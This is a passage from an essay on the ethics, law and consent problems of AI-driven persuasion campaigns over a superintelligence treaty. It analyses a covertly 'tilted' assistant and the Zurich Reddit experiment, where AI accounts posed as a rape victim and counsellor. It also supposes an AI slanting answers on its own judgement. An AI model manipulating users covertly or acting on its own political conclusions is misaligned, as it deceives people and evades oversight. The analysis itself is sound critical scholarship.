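The philosopher John Dewey took Lippmann's diagnosis seriously but rejected rule by experts. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even though the shoemaker may know best how to mend it. He also argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of their own. He wanted better conditions for debate and persuasion, so that ordinary people could judge what expert knowledge meant for them.

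The shoe analogy works poorly for a catastrophe that has not happened, because nobody has experienced it. It works better for the treaty's costs, since people know what it would mean to lose a job or wait longer for a medicine. Lafont makes a similar distinction about Covid-19, arguing that epidemiologists and economists could explain the choices but had no special right to decide how much economic risk was worth taking to save lives.

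Dewey said little about how an ignorant public would become a competent one, and Lippmann's evidence still counts against easy optimism. But political arrangements can cause the ignorance used to justify them. Lafont recalls that opponents of women's suffrage cited women's ignorance of politics at a time when women had little access to education or public life. A sponsor who expects voters to misunderstand the danger has a reason to inform them, and manipulating them instead would leave them no better prepared for the next decision.

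### Being right and being in charge

Even if the sponsor really does know best, that may not give it the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people are better judges of what should be done, but calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that they may therefore rule. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate about giving economists more votes, Estlund argued that authority has to be justifiable to all reasonable citizens, and that some of them could doubt that the economists know best.

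The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. This is a real difficulty, because Estlund has to say whose doubts are reasonable without counting only those of democrats.

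But Caplan's answer is useful only if people can identify who knows best. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that many political questions are too complex for sufficiently robust expertise to exist. *Authority and Expertise* adds that even when citizens have reason to follow an expert, different citizens may have reason to follow different experts. Both problems are acute for superintelligence because experts disagree widely about the danger.

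An expert who publishes a warning does not claim to be anyone's boss, because its readers still make the decision. Estlund's objection applies when the expert starts to control what others hear. The developer of the tilted assistant reasons from "we are right about the danger" to "we may decide which arguments our users see first", and the second claim needs its own justification.

### People who cannot vote yet

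Future generations may have more at stake in a catastrophe than anyone alive, but they have no vote, so a sponsor might claim to speak for them. Speaking for them doesn't require deception. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who openly advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The treaty's opponents could make the same claim as the sponsor, since future people might want the medicines that a restricted technology would have produced.

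Lafont objects to letting any institution bypass the present electorate to represent future generations, because this suggests that voters need not consider them. In Lafont's view, institutions should instead help voters take a longer view. That may be a lot to ask of people who will bear the burdens and never see the benefits.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley note that if the far future outweighs almost everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today. Democratic governments cannot adopt that policy because voters would not accept it. Shulman and Thornley would instead base policy on what citizens already value, chiefly their own safety, and on what they are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

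Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a great deal of effort to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose officials value preventing one death at $10 million, a catastrophe would kill 340 million Americans, and a programme cuts its risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on this kind of analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave the far future overwhelming weight.

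If they are right, a campaign only has to inform people about the danger and what would reduce it, not give them new values. It could still mislead them, since the $3.4 trillion depends entirely on an estimate of a tenth of a percentage point. But critics can examine a published estimate, whereas people may never notice that a campaign has changed their values.

### What a state may promote

Democratic governments sometimes try to change values. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012), the political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues that a state must protect the free speech of racists but need not be neutral about what they say. In his view, it may defend the freedom and equality of all citizens through speeches, schools, and public holidays such as Martin Luther King Jr. Day, and by refusing to subsidize groups that oppose equality.

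Brettschneider argues that the state may not coerce people into giving up their views, and that it may promote only the values on which democratic citizenship depends. The state could therefore argue against racial hatred but not for a particular religion.

Democracy seems to presuppose survival, because nobody can be a free and equal citizen after extinction. But almost everyone already favours survival, so a campaign for it would change few minds. The sponsor wants to promote a treaty, and the case for the treaty depends on an estimate of the danger and a judgement about which sacrifices are acceptable. Someone who opposes the treaty because they think it would help a dictatorship or delay a cure is not rejecting the equality that democratic laws presuppose, as a racist does.

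A state may therefore declare that human survival matters and publish its evidence. But when it argues for the treaty, it joins an ordinary political dispute and must follow the rules for one. Those rules can be strict. In 1995 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money on one side of a referendum. Brettschneider's limit on coercion would also need an addition to cover AI campaigns, since the tilted assistant coerces nobody.

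### Unequal persuaders

Cohen's ideal requires equality as well as good reasons. Suppose every voter talks to a chatbot from each side of the treaty debate. The supporters' chatbot moves opinion 12 points towards the treaty, the opponents' chatbot moves it 8 points away, and the effects add up, for a net shift of 4 points towards the treaty. If the two sides had equally good arguments and swapped systems, opinion would shift 4 points the other way, so the result would depend on who had the better software.

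Rich campaigns have always been able to buy more advertising. With AI, the company that supplies models to both sides may also have a stake in the outcome, and it could keep its most persuasive model for itself.

There is some evidence that competition between persuaders helps people find the truth. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters were evenly matched, the judges heard both sides and could see which quotations were genuine, and every question had a correct answer.

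A public argument about a treaty guarantees none of this. If supporters talk only to the chatbot that favours the treaty and opponents only to the one that opposes it, two equally strong systems may just push them further apart. It is also unclear what balance would look like. McKenna observes that people tend to think a fair selection of arguments would favour their own side. Equal time for both sides would mislead the public if the evidence strongly supported one of them.

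Cohen adds that people are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can escape its results. His example, in a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, is a firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere and so has little reason to deliberate seriously with workers about labour standards. A developer able to move its laboratory abroad if the treaty passed could also escape the results, as could a sponsor able to keep adjusting its chatbot after each lost vote until it won one.

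## Who may run a campaign

An actor's standing, meaning its entitlement to run a campaign, depends on who appointed it, who can stop it and what it could gain. A voter would have different grounds for complaint against a ministry, an AI company and an AI system, even if each held the same conversation with that voter.

Governments have the most familiar claim to run a campaign. Voters elect them partly to deal with dangers that nobody can handle alone, and can remove them at the next election. Parliaments can question their ministers in the meantime. But a government also controls the police and much of the evidence, and it wants to stay in office. If a treaty is a president's main achievement, campaigning for it in an election year also promotes the president. Governments also have a narrower mandate than they like to claim, because people who elected a party over the cost of living have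 not asked it to change their minds about superintelligence.

### The American ban on covert propaganda

Since 1951 the US Congress has attached a propaganda ban to its spending laws. The current version forbids federal agencies and their contractors to spend money "for publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. As Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies the ban to material that is purely partisan, self-glorifying, or covert, meaning that it appears to come from someone outside the agency. Officials who knowingly break the ban risk a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison.

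Politicians mostly invoke the ban against their opponents. In March 2026, for example, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleged that an airport video broke the ban by blaming long queues on a "Democrat shutdown".

The ruling most relevant to AI campaigns is the Government Accountability Office's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was promoting a proposed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at the same moment. On 29 September, Thunderclap posted "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it" from 980 accounts, and the message may have reached 1.8 million people.

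The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had written the message, but their friends did not. GAO ruled the message covert propaganda because the agency had written it for those friends and hidden its role from them. GAO cleared another EPA campaign, in which people also posted ready-made messages, because those messages ended with the name of the agency's account. By this reasoning, an American agency could not use the undisclosed messengers, even if every messenger knew who had written the script and sincerely agreed with it.

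The EPA (2016) rejected the finding, arguing that it had paid nobody and that supporters could rewrite the message before posting it. GAO had cleared the Defense Department of wrongdoing for giving talking points to retired officers who appeared in the media as analysts, because the department had not engaged them to deliver a particular message. This distinction seems to leave a gap. An agency could use AI to prepare tailored arguments for hundreds of friendly commentators, and as long as they chose their own words and took no money, their audiences might never learn where the arguments came from.

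Enforcement is weak too. The EPA disciplined nobody. GAO issued its decision 13 months after public comments on the rule closed, when the EPA had already made the rule final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, no federal agency monitors the government's public relations, so a member or committee of Congress has to ask GAO to investigate. A covert treaty campaign could easily be over before anyone asked for an investigation.

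American law is more permissive about open advocacy. In 2010 GAO cleared a government website that argued for the administration's health reforms while Congress was still debating them, so an agency could probably run the labelled adviser even though it takes one side. But another provision forbids agencies from clearly appealing to the public to contact Congress about pending legislation. GAO found that the EPA had broken this rule with two links in a blog post to pages with buttons leading to letters to Congress. The older Anti-Lobbying Act, which carries civil penalties, expressly mentions ratification. The agency would therefore need to prevent its chatbot from replying "write to your senators" when a citizen asked how to help, which is difficult because the software writes a new answer each time.

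### Audiences abroad

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorises the State Department to inform and influence people in other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, Congress later added two limits to protect Americans. It barred officials from distributing this material at home in 1972, and from spending public diplomacy money to influence American opinion in 1985.

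The internet made the first limit impractical. *Public Law 112-239* (2012) allowed the State Department and the government's international broadcasters to supply their material within the United States on request. It kept the ban on using these programmes to influence American opinion, so it is an exaggeration to say that it legalised propaganda against Americans. USAGM (2019), the agency that now runs the broadcasters, still told its staff not to try to build an audience in the United States. Sager's *Apple Pie Propaganda?* argues more carefully that the repeal made the government more transparent but also gave it great power to influence the public covertly.

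The old and new rules both apply only to the State Department and the broadcasters. Other agencies fall under the general ban on propaganda, but only for activity "within the United States". Foreign voters therefore get much less protection. In 2024 Reuters reported that during the Covid-19 pandemic the American military had used fake social media accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines, where it was the main one available at the time.

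If standing depends on a mandate, this arrangement is backwards. Americans can vote against a U.S. government that deceives them, but Filipinos have no vote in American elections. The sponsor of the foreign campaign could reply that its treaty would protect both countries. Even if it did, the target population would have no way to stop the campaign.

### Promotion in Britain

British rules mainly govern tone and relevance. The Government Communication Service requires official communications to be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical". Civil servants may justify a controversial policy and present it as positively as the facts warrant, but they may not defend it in party political terms or attack groups that oppose it. Under these rules, an agency could promote a treaty that ministers had adopted, but its chatbot could not call the treaty's opponents reckless.

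Separate rules cover AI. Government Communications promises to tell people when they are dealing with an AI service and to avoid misleading content. Staff must oversee how a chatbot is configured and tested before it goes live, but they need not check each reply. Some unchecked replies could be manipulative. In the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, a model given a persuasive goal, but no instruction to manipulate, used manipulative tactics in nearly 9% of its replies on public policy.

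The British rules allow the government to publish one-sided campaign material until the last 28 days before a referendum. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the government spent about £9.3 million on a leaflet, sent to every household, that argued for staying. Opponents called it an abuse of public money, with some justification, because their own side had no comparable public funding. But the government's role was public knowledge, newspapers criticized the leaflet's claims in detail, and a majority voted to leave. A government that campaigns in this way can lose, which limits the damage it does to the vote.

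### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

American and British rules on propaganda apply to officials. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies and individuals as well, and has done so since 2 February 2025. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold. The tilted assistant shows how they work:

| Condition | Application to the tilted assistant |
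|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met if the developer offers the chatbot in the EU |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, since every statement may be true |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Possible if users vote or sign petitions differently; a changed opinion may not be enough |
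| The behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Hard to show |

On the second condition, the Commission's guidelines give misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people do not notice other content, as an example of a subliminal technique. A developer who puts the favourable arguments first and plays down the objections is doing something similar. The labelled adviser is in a safer position because, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary, the guidelines treat an appeal to reason and emotion as lawful persuasion if it also explains the system's aims and how it works.

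The words "aim or effect" came out of a long negotiation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques and were intended to change behaviour. The final text also covers systems that change it unintentionally.

Whether a beneficial campaign could break the law depends mostly on the fourth condition, significant harm. The Act contains no exception for good intentions. But a campaign that does no significant harm falls outside the ban, even if it is manipulative. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines list subliminal techniques that encourage healthy choices as unlikely to cause such harm. A treaty's sponsor might argue that its campaign is also unlikely to cause it.

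The comparison with healthy choices is weak, because a treaty burdens people who may gain nothing from it. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that significant harm includes financial and economic harm, so losing a job because of the treaty might seem to count. The worker would still have to show that the chatbot's answers caused the loss through many people's votes and a legislature's decision. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. A covert treaty campaign would therefore probably escape Article 5(1)(a), because nobody could prove that it caused significant harm. If manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them, the law addresses only part of the problem.

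*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) identifies a related weakness in the case of therapeutic chatbots, which can influence someone over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. A treaty campaign could influence people just as gradually, with no single reply that looks like a violation.

The penalties also differ between actors. A company can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service running the foreign campaign could claim that exemption.

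### Political advertising in the EU

A second EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, fits treaty campaigns better because it does not require proof of harm. It has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, so it would normally cover a script supporting ratification that a sponsor pays a streamer to read. The advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising companies may not sell political advertising about that vote to sponsors from outside the EU.

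The regulation is harder to apply to chatbots. Its definition includes work that a sponsor does in-house, which might cover a developer that biases its own assistant, though it was written mainly for advertisements. Its limits on targeting concern messages sent to people selected using their personal data, so they may not apply to the labelled adviser, which is open to everyone and adapts only after the conversation starts. The ban on foreign sponsors would also not cover a campaign aimed at a vote in parliament.

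Strict rules can also put small groups at a disadvantage. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with its rules, which removed one of the cheapest ways for a small group to reach voters with a labelled message. Large developers do not have this difficulty because they already have an audience.

### What developers know and what they want

AI developers have a different claim to be heard, which is that they see what their systems can do before anyone else does. A company that discovered a serious danger and kept quiet would deserve blame. But nobody elected them, and almost any rule about AI will help or hurt their business. Strict safety tests may favour the large companies that can afford them, and a ban would hurt the companies closest to building what it prohibits. Developers may also benefit from alarming the public, since a warning that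 a product could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful.

People and companies with these interests funded AI policy campaigns in 2025 and 2026. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it had raised $100 million. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on ads supporting federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The law does not require Build American AI to name its donors.

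Build American AI also reportedly paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays a *Wired* investigation that describes two phases. In the first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. Some of the posts were labeled as advertising but did not make clear who was paying. In the second, marketing agencies allegedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video about the threat from China and suggested that they bring up the subject while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because the political message made them uncomfortable.

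The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the opposite policy. In October 2025 it published a statement, open for anyone to sign, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with trade unions, religious groups and Protect Democracy. It too pays people with followings, through its Digital Media Accelerator, which openly invites creators to apply for money to make content about the risks of AI.

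The institute has no AI product to sell, which makes its conflict of interest smaller than a developer's, but its reputation and future donations depend on people taking the danger seriously. Most of its wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company, was an early donor. Developers also fund the side that favours regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future's agenda.

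GAO's reasoning about Thunderclap suggests that both sides should tell an influencer's followers, not just the influencer, who is paying, because the message is meant for the followers. An advertising label that omits the funder doesn't do this, and neither does a public grants programme if the creator never mentions the grant in the video. GAO's rule doesn't bind either side, since neither is a federal agency, but their audiences need the information for the same reason.

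Suppose a viewer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is serious hears a warning about it. A speaker with nothing to gain would issue the warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not, so the viewer should raise the estimate to 90%. A speaker who profits from the warning might issue it 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, so the viewer should raise the estimate only to 60%. The same arithmetic applies to a paid reassurance. Someone who mistakes a sponsored message for a friend's independent opinion will give it too much weight, even if the message is sincere.

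### Publishing a view and tilting an assistant

Developers may still argue for their views in public. When Amodei published his call for a slowdown, readers knew who he was and what his company sold, and critics could quote and answer him. The developer of the tilted assistant may hold the same opinion, but that opinion reaches people who came for help with their own question and expect the answer to serve them.

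A drug company may advertise its pills, but if it secretly pays a pharmacist to recommend them, patients can object even if the pills work, because they took the recommendation as advice. Many countries place special duties on doctors, lawyers and financial advisers because their clients cannot easily check what they are told and have to rely on it. Krook makes a similar point about chatbots, arguing that trust makes people vulnerable to manipulation and that human-like chatbots attract more of it.

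The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since 2014 that online companies people depend on should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such companies also owe duties to their shareholders, and that a vague duty of loyalty might improve their reputation without changing how they make money. Their objection is a fair warning about relying on fiduciary law to control developers. It also strengthens the case against the tilted assistant, since a company that already has conflicting duties to its users and investors should not add a political cause of its own.

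Slant is harder to expose in an AI assistant than in a newspaper, so a developer cannot easily justify it by pointing out that newspapers have always slanted their coverage. Readers usually know a newspaper's outlook and often choose it for that reason. They also all see the same front page, so a rival can expose a distortion. An assistant gives each user a different answer in private. An outsider would have to ask it thousands of test questions to establish a pattern, and the developer could change the model the next day.

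A better reply, which defenders of nudging make, is that some slant is unavoidable, because every developer chooses what to train its model on and which answers to reward. The objection to the tilted assistant therefore has to be about why the developer chose its slant. If new research shows that a technology is more dangerous than people thought, the developer should update the assistant's answers, just as it would correct a cooking temperature. If the developer emphasizes the danger more because the Senate is about to vote on the treaty, it is campaigning. One test is whether the developer would have made an equally large change in the other direction if the research had counted against the treaty.

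Some developers believe that a balanced answer understates the danger. They can say so in their own name, on their own website or in a clearly marked notice beside the chat window. They would lose some influence over users who trust the assistant more than the company, but they have no right to that extra influence.

### The developers' own rules

The leading developers have published rules that would mostly forbid the tilted assistant. In the constitution for Claude released in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing". By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Anthropic also asks Claude to judge the company's own policy positions as even-handedly as anything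 else, and this would include any treaty the company promoted.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", and count "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. This nearly describes the tilted assistant, although "of its own" leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers OpenAI's agenda. The Model Spec permits persuasive political writing for a general audience but not manipulation aimed at particular individuals or groups.

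The two companies treat their customers' campaigns differently. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "political campaigning" and "lobbying". Anthropic loosened its rules two months earlier to allow more ordinary advocacy, but they forbid deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Read literally, OpenAI's policy could stop an agency from building the labelled adviser, the most open of the four campaigns, on OpenAI's models. A broad ban is easier to enforce than one that requires judgements about deception, but it also blocks honest uses.

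Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. The threshold concerns how much harm a model could do if misused, whereas the Anthropic and OpenAI texts cover how a model should behave in each conversation. A modest slant towards a treaty would probably fall well below the threshold.

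Published rules give users and journalists a standard to hold a company to, but the company writes them, interprets them and can change them. A model may also fail to follow them. In May 2025, Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. If that is right, one person with access used a popular assistant for a political purpose without the company's approval.

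### AI systems acting on their own judgement

An AI system could also slant its answers without anyone telling it to. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and searched for what the company or Musk might have said. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation.

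A more capable system might do this deliberately. Suppose it concludes, perhaps correctly, that a treaty is the only way to avert a catastrophe and that people are too slow to see it. It might know more than any government adviser. But nobody elected it, no court can punish it in the ordinary sense, and people cannot yet check its judgement well enough to know when to defer to it. It may also have a stake in the outcome, because a treaty on AI would decide which systems may exist and what people may do with them.

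An AI's mistakes would also be harder for a society to absorb. If 10,000 human advisers each decide independently, and each is as likely to favor the treaty as to oppose it, the two camps will usually differ by about 100 people, or 1% of the total. If 10,000 copies of one model give the advice, they will tend to lean the same way, and a single error in training could affect all of them. Anthropic gives this correlation between copies as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own conclusions. It asks Claude to raise disagreements through legitimate channels and to avoid drastic action on its own initiative.

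An AI may still answer a question honestly. If a user asks whether experts fear a technology, an accurate answer may well increase support for a treaty, but withholding it would be a different kind of failure. Questions about which side to take are harder, because an assistant that gives the same verdict to 100 million people could unintentionally affect the result of a vote, whereas a friend who answers influences only one voter. Yet some users would make a better decision if they heard a verdict. An assistant that declines to give one can still help them by setting out the evidence and the best arguments on each side, and by identifying which disputed facts would settle the matter.

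## Consent

Even a sponsor with a good claim to run a campaign has to consider the consent of the people it wants to persuade. Consent is simplest when one person decides and bears most of the consequences, as when a patient agrees to an operation. A persuasion campaign addresses millions of people who would give different answers, and if it succeeds, the resulting treaty binds everyone, including those who refused to listen.

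### What people might agree to

Someone who opens a chat window agrees to spend time in a conversation, but that consent does not protect their judgement. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one neutrally. Participants had agreed to join a study and knew they would talk to a chatbot, but the researchers did not draw their attention to the framing. The two slanted chatbots moved people's preferences in opposite directions, though some people resisted, including over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured higher spending.

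A person can also agree to hear a case for the treaty. Because they know its aim, they can discount what they hear and look for opposing arguments. But consent to a debate does not cover an opponent who invents a life story.

The option to leave protects people from nagging and pressure. It protects them less when they don't know they are being influenced, and leaving doesn't undo the influence that has already occurred. Someone who relies on an AI assistant for work also has to give up all its other help to avoid its political influence. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, covertly steered users were more suspicious than others but kept using the chatbot, so continued use is poor evidence of consent.

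Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious accident victim, and it protects people who cannot speak for themselves. Voters can be asked directly, and a campaign sponsor who guesses their answer instead will usually conclude that they would agree. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all.

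Finally, a legislature or a referendum could authorise a campaign on everyone's behalf. Opponents could then argue against the campaign before it starts and seek to repeal the permission later. Authorisation does not protect individuals whose side loses the vote. If the vote comes after the campaign has begun, the circularity objection also applies, because the sponsor may have produced the approval it relies on.

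Individual and collective consent cannot replace each other. A citizen who chooses to talk to the labelled adviser has not agreed on other taxpayers' behalf to pay for it. A parliament can approve that funding, but doing so does not give consent for the adviser to lie to the citizen.

### Could they have agreed?

People sign forms they have not understood and say yes under pressure, so actual consent can be worth little. In "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), the philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed a Kantian test based on possible consent. Under this test, the way a person is treated must give them a real chance to agree or refuse. Coercion and deception both fail because they leave the person nothing to decide.

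Christine Korsgaard developed the same idea in "The Right to Lie" (1986), using Kant's example of a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender cannot agree to this. If she knew he would not repay and handed over the money anyway, she would be making a gift, and the false promise would not be the reason he got it. For Korsgaard, people can assent to how someone treats them only if they know what is going on and have some power over it.

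The tilted assistant fails this test. Suppose a user asks it to summarise the debate over the treaty. The developer's method works because the user takes a slanted summary for a fair one. A user who knew about the slant would treat the summary as advocacy. The user therefore has no chance to accept or refuse being persuaded this way, even if they might have liked the treaty anyway.

The labelled adviser passes the consent test at the start, since the citizen knows who runs it and what it is meant to achieve, and can end the conversation. It could still fail later, for example by making up a statistic, because the notice on the website doesn't cover that. O'Neill accepts that nobody can consent to every detail of a transaction, and requires only that people be able to accept or refuse its fundamental features. If the adviser chooses facts by their predicted effect on each listener, the agency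 should probably disclose this. Many people would carry on talking after learning this, which suggests the method does not depend on their ignorance.

The test can seem too strict. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagined a case in which only a lie can stop you from learning who committed a murder. If you found out, you could not hide that you knew, and the murderer would kill you. You would have good reason to consent to the lie, even though nobody could ask you without giving it away. People also agree in advance not to know something, as patients do when they join a trial without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo. Participants in the basic income experiment likewise knew that they might encounter persuasive information.

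So it seems better to apply the test to the whole arrangement, including anything people agreed to beforehand. The tilted assistant still fails the test, because a clause in its terms of service allowing the developer to "adjust answers in the public interest" would be too vague for users to know what they were accepting.

Korsgaard thinks some lies are permissible, such as lying to a murderer at the door who asks where his victim is hiding, because he is already counting on other people's honesty to do evil. This reasoning doesn't justify lying to voters who are unsure about a treaty, since they have deceived nobody.

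### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Their consent to persuasion does not extend to undisclosed AI accounts, which researchers at the University of Zurich used to join the debates between November 2024 and March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

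For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge ranked them in a tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay. One version of the system wrote generic arguments. Another tailored them to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. A third was trained on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum. The researchers checked every comment for harm. They falsely told one of their models that the users had given informed consent.

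The researchers' AI accounts on Reddit posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users award when a comment changes their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers said the AI was three to six times as successful as humans. A delta shows that a user publicly conceded a point, but not that their change of view lasted.

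The moderators' announcement to their users, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied the tactics in 1,532 of the comments. An AI model classified the comments, and people checked samples of its work. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was addressing or of others in the debate. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% disagreed with the other person or challenged their premises. The most common reasoning flaw, found in 44%, was treating a vivid example as evidence of how often something happens. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which of these tactics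 changed minds. They report that human commenters claimed authority much less often, but that comparison relies on earlier studies of other threads.

The invented identities are the clearest failure of consent. A user who reads "I am a survivor" takes it as testimony from someone who was there. Users had asked for arguments, but they could not have agreed to be persuaded this way, because if they had known that no such person existed, they would have had no testimony to consider.

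The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the study was crucial because the topic was so important. A treaty's sponsor could defend a persuasion campaign in the same way, citing larger stakes. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied similar questions using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

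According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee first. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and thought the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

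Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole, and no individual's consent could have covered it. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people.

Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the usual conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge gained must justify the study. Researchers must also explain themselves to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the Reddit moderators' permission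 as well. The sponsor of a persuasion campaign could not offer voters a remedy like data withdrawal, because they cannot take back their ballots after learning the truth.

### People who refuse to listen

Leaving the Reddit users alone endangered nobody, but people who refuse to hear about a catastrophic risk may endanger others. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by one percentage point, and each voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the referendum on it. Someone who votes against the treaty without hearing the case for it then causes one death on average. That is a serious harm to others, and not wanting to discuss the subject seems a poor excuse for it.

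The same arithmetic applies to someone who carelessly votes for a treaty that makes catastrophe more likely. It gives every voter a reason to consider the evidence, but it doesn't entitle anyone to decide for them.

Health officials may quarantine a traveller with a deadly infection without the traveller's consent, because the infection endangers others. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a Massachusetts pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. He still did not have to approve of the vaccine, and he could go on arguing against it.

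A duty to accept such a restriction does not imply a duty to let others change one's beliefs. The restriction is enough to prevent the harm. A patient who stays in isolation infects nobody, whatever they think of the rule, and a laboratory that obeys a treaty is no more dangerous if its director thinks the treaty is foolish. People under a restriction can also challenge it, as the traveller can by demanding a second test. If officials had tricked the traveller into believing the first result, an error might never be discovered.

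The comparison with quarantine fails here because a health officer enforces an existing law, whereas the sponsor is asking voters to make one. A sponsor can fairly reply that there will be no treaty to obey unless enough people vote for it. But people vote to decide whether the danger justifies the restriction, and a sponsor who treats opposition as an infection has already assumed that it does.

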